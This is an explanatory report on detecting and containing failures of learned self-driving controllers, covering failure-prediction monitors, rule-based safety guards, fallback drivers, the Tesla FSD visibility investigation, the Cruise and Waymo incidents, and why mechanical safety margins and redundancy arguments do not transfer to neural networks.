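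In the main comparison, Liang and colleagues used the test routes to set the alarm thresholds, allowing false alarms on at most 5% of safe frames. The monitor then warned before 50% of failures for DriveTransformer, 73% for UniAD and 71% for VAD. A more realistic test used thresholds chosen in advance and two sets of new routes.

| New routes | Driving model | False alarms (share of safe frames) | Failures with a warning | Mean warning time, counting misses as zero |
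|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 from the same benchmark | DriveTransformer | 6.4% | 72% | 1.16 s |
| | UniAD | 5.5% | 72% | 1.18 s |
| | VAD | 2.7% | 69% | 1.07 s |
| 20 from another benchmark | DriveTransformer | 2.9% | 68% | 1.08 s |
| | UniAD | 5.6% | 50% | 0.73 s |
| | VAD | 2.8% | 65% | 1.16 s |

When there was a warning, it came on average about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds before the failure, though the test counted at most two seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs about 14 metres to stop with hard braking. That is enough for automatic braking that starts immediately, but leaves very little time for a person who has to look up first. Warnings came later for collisions with moving road users than with fixed objects.

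The share of failures with a warning overstates how well all the monitors work, because a single alarm frame in the last two seconds counts as a success. On DriveTransformer, a rival monitor that ranked frames no better than chance still gave a warning before 32% of failures. Another rival, which measures how much recent plans and commands have changed, warned before 51%, slightly more than the new monitor's 50%. The new monitor was better at telling risky frames from safe ones. Given a random frame from just before a failure and a random safe frame, the new monitor gave the first a higher score 83% of the time, compared with 72% for that rival.

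A false-alarm rate of 5% means three seconds of alarm in every minute of safe driving. The simulated models fail so often that many alarms are still useful, but serious failures are much rarer on the road. If a robotaxi had one every 1,000 hours (an invented rate), the monitor would sound an alarm for about 50 of those hours to catch one two-second window. Liang and colleagues note that any use on real roads would need separate validation.

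The experiment helps explain how a controller can fail without reacting. The driving models' internal representations contained some evidence of the coming failure, yet the models continued with the plan that led to it. Most of this evidence was in the representation of the car's own motion and plan. When Liang and colleagues retrained the DriveTransformer monitor without that representation, the share of failures with a warning fell from 50% to 31%. The imitation objective does not require a model to turn such evidence into a warning.

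### Tesla's visibility detector

NHTSA is investigating whether a monitor in millions of Teslas with the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD) fails to warn drivers in time. The monitor is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images, and to alert the driver early enough to take over. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), the version that Tesla began releasing in November 2026 still needs a driver who watches the road at all times.

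Tesla's cars used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began switching to cameras alone. It introduced the degradation detector at the same time, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). On 28 November 2023 a Tesla with FSD engaged was in a fatal crash. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and the victim as a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day.

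NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 based on four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, EA26002. By then it had counted nine crashes, including one that was fatal and one with an injury. In the document opening the Engineering Analysis, NHTSA estimated that 3,203,754 vehicles were affected and listed six more recent incidents for analysis.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or raised an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two failures can have the same cause. When dust hides a car, the software stops detecting it, and a tracker usually drops an object after a few missed detections. The lane then appears empty in the list of objects. Unless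 the software distinguishes an empty lane from one the cameras cannot see, the planner receives no signal to slow down.

Tesla's analysis found that the updated detector may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reported this as "would have", which is stronger than NHTSA's wording. The update might not have prevented those crashes, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds in time. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. It also believed that crashes might have gone unreported for part of the period, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

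On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise a condition after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. At 30 metres per second, a car reaches a stopped vehicle 90 metres ahead in three seconds. If recognition takes 1.5 seconds and the alert another half-second, the driver has one second left.

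The letter also suggests that the detector is learned. In it, NHTSA asked for the size of the training datasets for two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each. NHTSA also asked for counts of missed conditions and false alarms, and for details of any changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility. Such changes can make a detector less sensitive to real danger. In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied the effect on drivers.

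Tesla has publicly defended relying on cameras. Jalopnik quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). In April 2025 Tesla claimed that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The claim is plausible for some kinds of glare, because raw sensor readings may preserve detail that ordinary image processing loses in very bright areas, but raw readings cannot restore light that fog or dust has blocked. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its data on the method confidential, arguing that disclosure would harm it competitively.

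Tesla also claims that its cars travel more than 6 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, against about 660,000 for the average US driver. Nobody has independently audited these figures, and an average over all driving can hide poor performance in glare, as in the calibration example. NHTSA is also examining statements that might make drivers less watchful, including Tesla's post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

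Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA gave it until 23 September to answer the request about false braking. An Engineering Analysis is often the last step before a recall, but as of the start of December 2026, no recall or final finding in the case appeared to be public.

### Blind spots that monitor and controller share

A monitor is most valuable when the controller is wrong, so its average accuracy can be misleading. The chance that a dangerous error gets past both is

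P(controller wrong) × P(monitor misses it | controller wrong).

Suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors on the road. If its monitor catches 90% of them, as it did in testing, 10 get through. But suppose 80 of the errors occur in low sun, which was rare in the data used to train both the controller and the monitor. If the monitor catches only 20% of those 80 and 95% of the other 20, then 65 errors get through, 64 of them in low sun.

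A monitor can miss the controller's failures if both were trained on the same data. If the recordings contain little airborne dust, the controller has not learned to drive in it and the monitor has not learned to recognise it. A controller also makes few mistakes on the examples it trained on, so a monitor that learns to predict failures from those examples has few failures to learn from. Liang and colleagues avoided this second problem by letting the controllers drive and recording their failures.

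The two models may also share an input or part of a network. A monitor that receives only the camera image cannot detect a car that the image does not show, although it may detect that the image is poor. A monitor that reads the controller's internal representations depends on the information that the controller's earlier layers have kept. A similar concern applies to Tesla's new on-screen display. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, the network that drives the car also generates a realistic video of its surroundings for the driver. If that network fails to represent a vehicle hidden by glare, the video may well show an empty road, so the driver could not use it as an independent check on the network.

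Tesla has not disclosed whether its detector and its driving network share training data, but both rely on cameras. Tesla itself concluded that the improved detector would have made no difference in six of the nine crashes. This suggests that a better camera-based monitor is not enough, but the evidence is limited because the sample is small and Tesla's analysis does not explain why the improved detector would not have helped in those six.

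Adding radar as a separate sensor should help, because radar waves are far longer than light waves and pass through fog and dust that scatter light. Lidar uses light and loses range in thick fog, so Jalopnik's claim that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar is too strong for lidar. Radar has weaknesses too, such as strong echoes from bridges and metal signs, so a system that combines radar with another sensor needs a rule for deciding which to trust when they disagree.

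Direct evidence from the road is scarce. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for the tests and internal messages behind it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) links the document to Tesla's decision to remove radar, but the document's title alone is not evidence of what any tests found. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash supports the general idea of a second system with its own sensors, but it assumed ideal sensors, so it provides no evidence about fog or glare. Uber's software had radar, lidar and cameras on the night of the crash and still failed to recognise the danger in time.

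The evidence for separate training data is also indirect. Liang and colleagues trained their monitor on recorded failures that the driving models had not been trained on, and it worked on new routes. But they did not compare it with an otherwise identical monitor trained only on the driving models' training data, so the benefit of the separate data remains unmeasured.

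## Independent checks, safe stops and remote help

A monitor's warning prevents a crash only if it leads to a different action. A separate checker can overrule the learned controller, the car can come to a safe stop, or a human can step in. All three rely on information about the scene, which may be as wrong as the controller's plan.

### Checking each command against rules

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues place their rule checker at the last point before a command reaches the pedals and steering. They tested it on TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a research network that learned to drive by imitation and uses cameras, lidar and radar. The checker, which they call a safety guard, works with the trained network as it is. At every time step:

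1. TFv6 proposes a command *x*₀ = (*u*₀, *s*₀), where *u* runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle) and *s* is the steering.
2. The guard collects the network's detected objects, its overhead map of the scene and its planned path, along with the radar readings.
3. Five rules convert this information into limits on the command. Four of them limit *u*, to deal with obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth limits steering at high speed.
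4. The guard sends the car the permitted command that is closest to the proposal.

In symbols, the last step is

*x*\* = arg min ½‖*x* − *x*₀‖², subject to *Dx* ≤ *g*,

where *g* lists the limits and *D* matches each one to *u* or *s*. Since each rule limits only one of the two controls, the answer for *u* is simply the lower of the proposed value and the strictest limit. A proposal that satisfies every rule goes through unchanged.

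The red-light rule calculates its limit on *u* from the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time, which is √(2*ad*) for distance *d* and braking *a*. It subtracts the car's actual speed, divides by a scaling constant, and cuts the result off at −1 and 1. Suppose the stop line is 16 metres away, the assumed braking is 4 m/s² and the constant is 5 m/s (invented figures). The highest safe speed is then 11.3 m/s. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the limit is about −0.5, so the guard replaces any throttle command with roughly half braking. At 10 m/s, the limit is about 0.26, which still allows gentle acceleration.

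The obstacle rule considers only objects near the planned path, so that a parked car at the kerb does not trigger braking. It uses the network's detections, but also treats a radar echo on the path as a solid object, even if the network has not recognised anything there. The radar check allowed the guard to stop the car in front of a wall painted with a road scene. The strongest models in the original *Fail2Drive* test failed on this kind of obstacle.

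Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded model three times on the 100 pairs of *Fail2Drive* routes in the CARLA simulator.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Familiar routes, TFv6 alone | Familiar routes, with guard | Altered routes, TFv6 alone | Altered routes, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3 | 92.3 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the car drove too slowly on 92% of routes, up from 72%, and more routes ran out of time. The driving score hardly changed on the altered routes because both collisions and lost progress reduce it.

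Part of the difference in scores may come from variation between runs, because the scores for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues produced the guarded scores in their own runs. The 10.6-point gain in success rate is probably too large for this variation to explain fully, but the one-point loss on familiar routes could easily be noise.

The guard can block a dangerous command but cannot plan a better route. In one test, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car because no permitted command remained. The simulator recorded a timeout instead of a collision. On a real road, a car that stops partly in the oncoming lane could still cause a crash.

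The guard also depends on the network it checks. If TFv6 fails to detect a red light, the red-light rule does not trigger, and if it detects the light with low confidence, the rule applies only a weak limit. Only the radar channel offers some independence from the network's mistakes.

### Switching to a second driver

Wang and colleagues developed Argus, a framework that can find another route as well as brake. It has a hazard monitor, a simple rule-based driver, and a gate that switches control of the car between the learned driver and the rule-based one.

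The monitor predicts how the car and everything around it will move over the next three seconds. It draws a box around each object and enlarges the box to allow for errors, up to twice the original size for other vehicles. If the car's box overlaps another and the predicted collision is not receding, the monitor records a hazard. It also records a hazard when the car is about to run a stop signal or has stalled without a valid reason.

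In the setting that worked best for the model UniAD, the gate hands control to the rule-based driver when four of the last five checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, and hands it back after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard. While in control, the rule-based driver searches a grid of the surroundings for a way round fixed obstacles and sets its speed with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following other vehicles at a safe distance.

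Wang and colleagues tested Argus in CARLA with three end-to-end models on 240 routes, repeating each experiment five times. The table covers the 220 short routes. In the "perfect information" runs, the simulator gave Argus the true positions of all objects.

| Model | Condition | Routes completed without violations | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Alone | 14.6% | 8.2 |
| | With Argus, camera perception | 32.7% | 4.3 |
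| | With Argus, perfect information | 38.6% | 4.2 |
| UniAD | Alone | 14.1% | 10.7 |
| | With Argus, camera perception | 39.6% | 4.9 |
| | With Argus, perfect information | 52.3% | 3.9 |
| VAD | Alone | 17.3% | 10.7 |
| | With Argus, camera perception | 39.1% | 5.2 |
| | With Argus, perfect information | 44.6% | 4.1 |

With or without Argus, none of the models completed any of the 20 long routes without a violation. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 150% in driving score, but this is misleading because it averages a 54% gain on the short routes with a 247% gain on the long ones, where scores rose from less than 1 point out of 100 to about 2.

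Argus also comes with a formal guarantee that it will detect every hazard on its list and keep the car safe if perception and the model of vehicle movement are accurate. Yet even with perfect information about the scene, the cars still had about four collisions per kilometre. The monitor must still predict where everything will go, and its predictions are simple. For example, it projects that pedestrians will keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. The guarantee for the rule-based driver also covers only stalling and rear-end collisions with whatever is ahead. That driver's settings would need changing for a real car, because they include braking of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road.

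With camera perception, Argus took over before 94% of violations, but about 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. A small test with UniAD on ten routes showed the same trade-off between speed and false alarms as the braking delay in Tempe. The gate missed no violations when it acted on a single check, but 70% of its takeovers were unnecessary. It missed half the violations when it waited for eight of the last ten checks.

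Waiting for several checks also takes time. With camera perception, one check took about 365 milliseconds, mostly to build the overhead view of the scene. If a real car ran checks at that rate, the first and fourth would be about 1.1 seconds apart, and at 50 km/h it would travel about 15 metres between them.

### When perception is unstable

Simple safety controllers such as automatic emergency braking usually assume that perception errors are rare, brief and independent. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) found in simulation that these controllers can fail when this assumption is wrong, even though their own code is correct. If an object disappears from the list of detected objects and then returns, the controller may treat it as new and brake too late.

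A checker can allow for this by remembering objects that have just disappeared. The guard for TFv6 remembers an obstacle for a short time after confirming it. Ganiuly and colleagues slowed the car whenever perception became unstable, as one of several safeguards that together reduced the risk of collision. But a checker that remembers objects may also keep braking for one that was never there, so engineers still have to decide how much to trust each reading.

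### Stopping is also a manoeuvre

When checks and corrections are not enough, a driverless car should reach a minimal risk condition. The simplest way is to brake to a halt in the lane. This needs little information about the surroundings, but leaves the car blocking traffic. Pulling over gets it out of the way, but the car has to keep driving with a fault, and it needs information about where the kerb is and whether the way is clear.

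The choice between pulling over and staying put is especially important after a collision. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, used software called the Collision Detection Subsystem to make it. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the subsystem based its decision on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. If it misjudged any of these, the car could stop in the wrong way.

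### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise commissioned an external investigation, which produced two reports, according to Koopman (2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a 109-page report, largely about who knew what and when. The engineering firm Exponent wrote an 86-page technical analysis, which Cruise published with redactions.

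Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the impact, and concluded that it could not have predicted the first collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Cruise car then hit the pedestrian, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

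Cruise told NHTSA that the car "braked aggressively", but Carrier Management (2024), summarising Exponent's analysis, reports that it slowed only marginally, a fraction of a second before the impact. Both accounts can be true if the car braked hard but too late to lose much speed.

The car had now stopped, and staying there would have been the safest response. Several errors led it to move again:

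- Most of the woman's body was below the lidar's field of view, and the software lost track of her.
- The software classified the impact as a side collision, for which its planned response was to pull over.
- Because of an error in its estimate of its own position, the car did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors or the car's maintenance.

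The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over, and she was seriously injured. The investigators, quoted by IoT World Today, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

Responding to the most likely type of crash is risky when a mistake can be so harmful. Suppose the penalty for blocking a lane is 5 and the penalty for moving with a person under the car is 10,000 (invented figures). Pulling over is then better only if the probability that someone is under the car is below 5/10,000, or one in 2,000. Even if the software assigns a 99% probability to a harmless side collision, the car should stay where it is. In this case the system had also tracked a pedestrian until moments earlier, so her disappearance from the list of objects was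 a reason for more caution.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. It told NHTSA that the new version would have kept the car stationary in the same situation. The filing does not show whether the part that misclassified the collision was learned or hand-written. Using driving records and simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles with the old subsystem. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's was in October 2025, would cover those distances in 5 to 50 weeks.

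The public learned of the dragging later than it should have. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. At the briefings, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators, so its account of Cruise's intentions relies on one side's recollections and documents.

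Remote staff did not prevent the second movement either. The software had already classified the crash and begun pulling the car over. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening.

By contrast, when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the child walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). This case was much easier because the child was not trapped, but a human had a chance to assess the scene before the car moved again.

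### Many cars stopping at once

A single stopped robotaxi is usually a minor nuisance, but many can stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at intersections around the city, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day. In some cases, a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

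A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Let *N* be the number of cars, *A* the number of assistants, *s* the time an assistant needs for each answer and *Z* the time a car drives between requests. When all the assistants are busy, the average stop lasts

*Ns*/*A* − *Z*.

Suppose 1,000 cars share 40 remote assistants, each answer takes half a minute, and each car normally asks for help once every two hours. On average, only about four assistants are busy, so cars hardly ever wait. In a power cut, each car might need help after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can give 80 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 12.5 minutes on average and is stopped for 7.5 of them. About 600 cars are then standing still at any moment. These figures are invented, but they show that a service with ten times the staff it normally needs can still be overwhelmed when every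 car has the same problem at once.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event makes many supposedly independent vehicles fail at once. Stopping to request remote help may be reasonable for each car, but together the stopped cars block streets that fire engines and ambulances need. Reducing the number of requests reduces the backlog, but it also means that cars make some of the crossings without a human check.

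### The wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistance can also fail when there is no backlog. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction in clear daylight was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

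The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on and passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four before the Waymo car moved and one behind it. There was no collision.

The earlier school-bus recall concerned a priority in the car's software. In this case, the car responded correctly at first and made its mistake after a human assistant answered "No". The NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave that answer, what images they saw, or how the software weighed the answer against its own perception. The four passing cars may have made the bus look inactive, but that is speculation.

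Because a remote assistant only advises, the automated system should combine the answer with its own evidence. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 95%, and assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28.

A 28% chance of passing an active school bus is far too high, so the car should stay where it is. If a second assistant also answered "No", the probability would fall to about 0.8%, provided the two made mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same blurred image might not. Waiting for the bus to leave takes a minute or two and doesn't require a second assistant.

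Small error rates also matter because assistants may get many questions. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. If 300 of these weekly encounters led to a question while the bus's signals were active, and assistants wrongly answered "No" to 1% of those questions, three cars a week would receive permission to pass.

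The NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March 2026. When it opened the investigation in January, it expected to take 12 to 14 months. By the start of December 2026, it did not appear to have published a probable cause or further findings.

### Handing control to a person in the car

A remote assistant usually deals with a car that has already stopped, so a slow answer causes a delay rather than a danger. A driver who has to take over on a motorway may have only seconds to look up, understand the situation and act.

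In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. The fastest needed about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 135 metres in 4.5 seconds and 180 metres in 6.

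Drivers tend to respond faster in an emergency, averaging around three seconds in many experiments. But these experiments generally measure when a driver first touches the controls or switches off the automation, which can happen before the driver understands the danger.

The monitors that Liang and colleagues tested gave an average warning of under two seconds, which is shorter than these takeover times. The average takeover time would also be a poor basis for a design, because many drivers need longer.

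A Level 3 system allows the driver to look away, so it has to ask for help early and keep driving in the meantime. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres in that time. A system can give that much notice of a motorway exit on its map, but not of a lorry that suddenly sheds its load, so the regulation also requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent.

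## Why mechanical safety margins do not carry over to learned software

The ten seconds' notice in UN Regulation No. 157 is a safety margin because most drivers can take over in less time. Mechanical engineers also build margins into their parts and can often calculate how much protection a margin gives. Engineers lack most of what they would need to do the same calculation for a neural network.

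### Strength and load

Suppose a factory makes steel rods that break at 500 kilonewtons on average, for machines that pull on them with 300 on average. Dividing 500 by 300 gives the safety factor, about 1.7. This ratio ignores variation. Some rods are weaker than average and some pulls are harder, so the engineers also measure the spread of both. They find a standard deviation of 30 for the strength and 40 for the load. If the two vary independently and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the margin index is

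(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) = (500 − 300) / √(30² + 40²) = 200/50 = 4,

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the strength, and μ₂ and σ₂ those of the load.

A rod breaks when the load exceeds its strength. Strength exceeds load by 200 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 50, so a rod breaks only when the difference falls at least four standard deviations below its mean. That happens about 3 times in 100,000. If the load and strength had standard deviations of 60 and 80, the safety factor would still be 1.7, but the reliability index (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) would drop from 4 to 2, and about 2 rods in 100 would break.

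The calculation, and the maintenance that keeps it valid, depend on four conditions:

- engineers can measure the load, and a larger load is always harder to bear;
- the part responds smoothly, so a rod that holds 400 kilonewtons also holds 399;
- engineers know how strength and load vary, because they have tested samples;
- parts weaken through wear, which an inspection can find before they break.

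### The same conditions for a neural network

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no single scale runs from easy images to hard ones. Engineers can thicken simulated fog until a detector fails, much as they would increase a mechanical load until a part breaks, but the result applies only to the sun angle, road surface and clothing in that test. Ten such conditions with five levels each give almost ten million combinations. It is also not always clear which changes make a scene harder. Removing the cones from roadworks made PlanT 2.0 fail, even though this does not look like an increase in load.

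Networks can also respond abruptly to tiny changes. Take a very simple detector that multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "pedestrian". If an attacker changes every value by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

ε × Σ|*w*ᵢ|.

If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is one brightness level out of 255, the score falls by about 5.9. A score of 4 becomes −1.9, which lowers the confidence from 98% to 13% under the usual conversion. Nobody would see a difference between the two images. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would shift this score by only about 0.015, so ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to flip the answer. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but researchers have found small changes that flip the answer for many of them. A network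 that passes a test on one image may therefore give a different answer on another that looks identical.

The variation in the situations a car may meet is also unknown, because nobody has a representative sample of them. A steelworks, by contrast, can pull a few hundred rods apart and measure how their strength varies. In the rod example, suppose that one load in 100 comes from a kind of misuse that the engineers never sampled, with a mean of 450 instead of 300. About 16% of those loads break the rod. The overall failure rate is then about 16 in 10,000, some 50 times the calculated figure, even though the other 99% of loads follow the original curve. For a learned controller, much of the risk lies in situations that were rare or absent in its data.

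Mechanics can measure wear and replace a part before it fails. A brake pad starts out about 10 millimetres thick, and a garage replaces it when 2 or 3 are left. The numbers inside a network do not change between updates, so there is no comparable wear to measure. The world around it does change, for example when a new type of scooter appears, road markings are altered or a spring is unusually wet. Waymo's flood recall covers software going back to March 2022, but an inspection of that software in 2023 would have found no wear.

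A self-driving car still has brakes, tyres, cameras and wiring that wear out, and the mechanical calculation remains valid for those.

### Two channels with one cause

Where a single part is not reliable enough, engineers often fit two. If each fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million uses, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Now let *c* be the fraction of each channel's failures that come from a cause affecting both. With *p* for the failure rate of one channel,

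P(both fail) ≈ *cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)².

With *c* = 10%, the first term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is less than 1 in 100 million. The pair is therefore about 1,000 times more likely to fail than it would be if the channels failed independently. A third channel hardly helps if the shared cause disables all three, because the first term stays the same. The only effective remedy is to reduce *c*, and even at 1% the pair would fail once in a million uses.

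Hardware designers usually count on parts wearing out at different times, but they know that one bad batch of steel or one design mistake can make them all fail. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* argues that redundancy can make hardware much more reliable because parts wear out independently, but that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software, whose faults are design faults.

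Two copies of one network are the extreme case, because they produce the same answer when given the same image. They share every error in what the network has learned, so *c* is 100% for those errors. The second copy protects only against a failed chip. Cars in a fleet that run the same software also share its errors, as Waymo found when one release changed how its cars behaved around school buses.

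Suppose 3,000 cars each have a 1 in 3,000 chance of a certain failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one car fails each day, and the operator can send someone to deal with it. If they all have the same trigger, which occurs on one day in 3,000, no car fails for about eight years and then all 3,000 fail together. Both cases average one failure a day. San Francisco's power cut was a partial example of the second case, with many cars needing help at once.

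### Programs that different people wrote

An obvious way to reduce *c* is N-version programming, in which separate teams write separate programs and the programs vote. Its supporters assumed that independent teams would make independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately under instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment, and 27 did. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had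 already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect only about 126 inputs with more than one failure, given their individual failure rates. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

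The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numbers are rounded. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

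Diversity still helped. According to their failure counts, a program picked at random failed on about 702 of the million inputs, while two picked at random both failed on about 13. A second program therefore removed all but about 2% of the failures. If failures were independent, both programs would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. The experiment is an argument against multiplying failure rates to estimate how often both programs fail, but its designers explicitly did not conclude that the method never works.

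Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their result was for one problem and that the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argue that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

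There is reason to expect a larger *c* for two driving networks than for two students' programs, because networks trained on the same recordings can share blind spots, as a monitor and its controller can. No experiment on the scale of Knight and Leveson's appears to have measured *c* for commercial driving software.

The system's response when its channels disagree also matters. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ, and an Airbus A310 flap control that disconnects if its channels disagree. A train is usually safe when stopped at a red signal, but it may not be safe for a car to stop in a motorway lane whenever its two networks disagree.

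### How many miles would be enough

If nobody can calculate a network's margin, the alternative is to drive it and count. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal event in any one mile. The chance of *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

This is the rule of three. After *n* miles without an event, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

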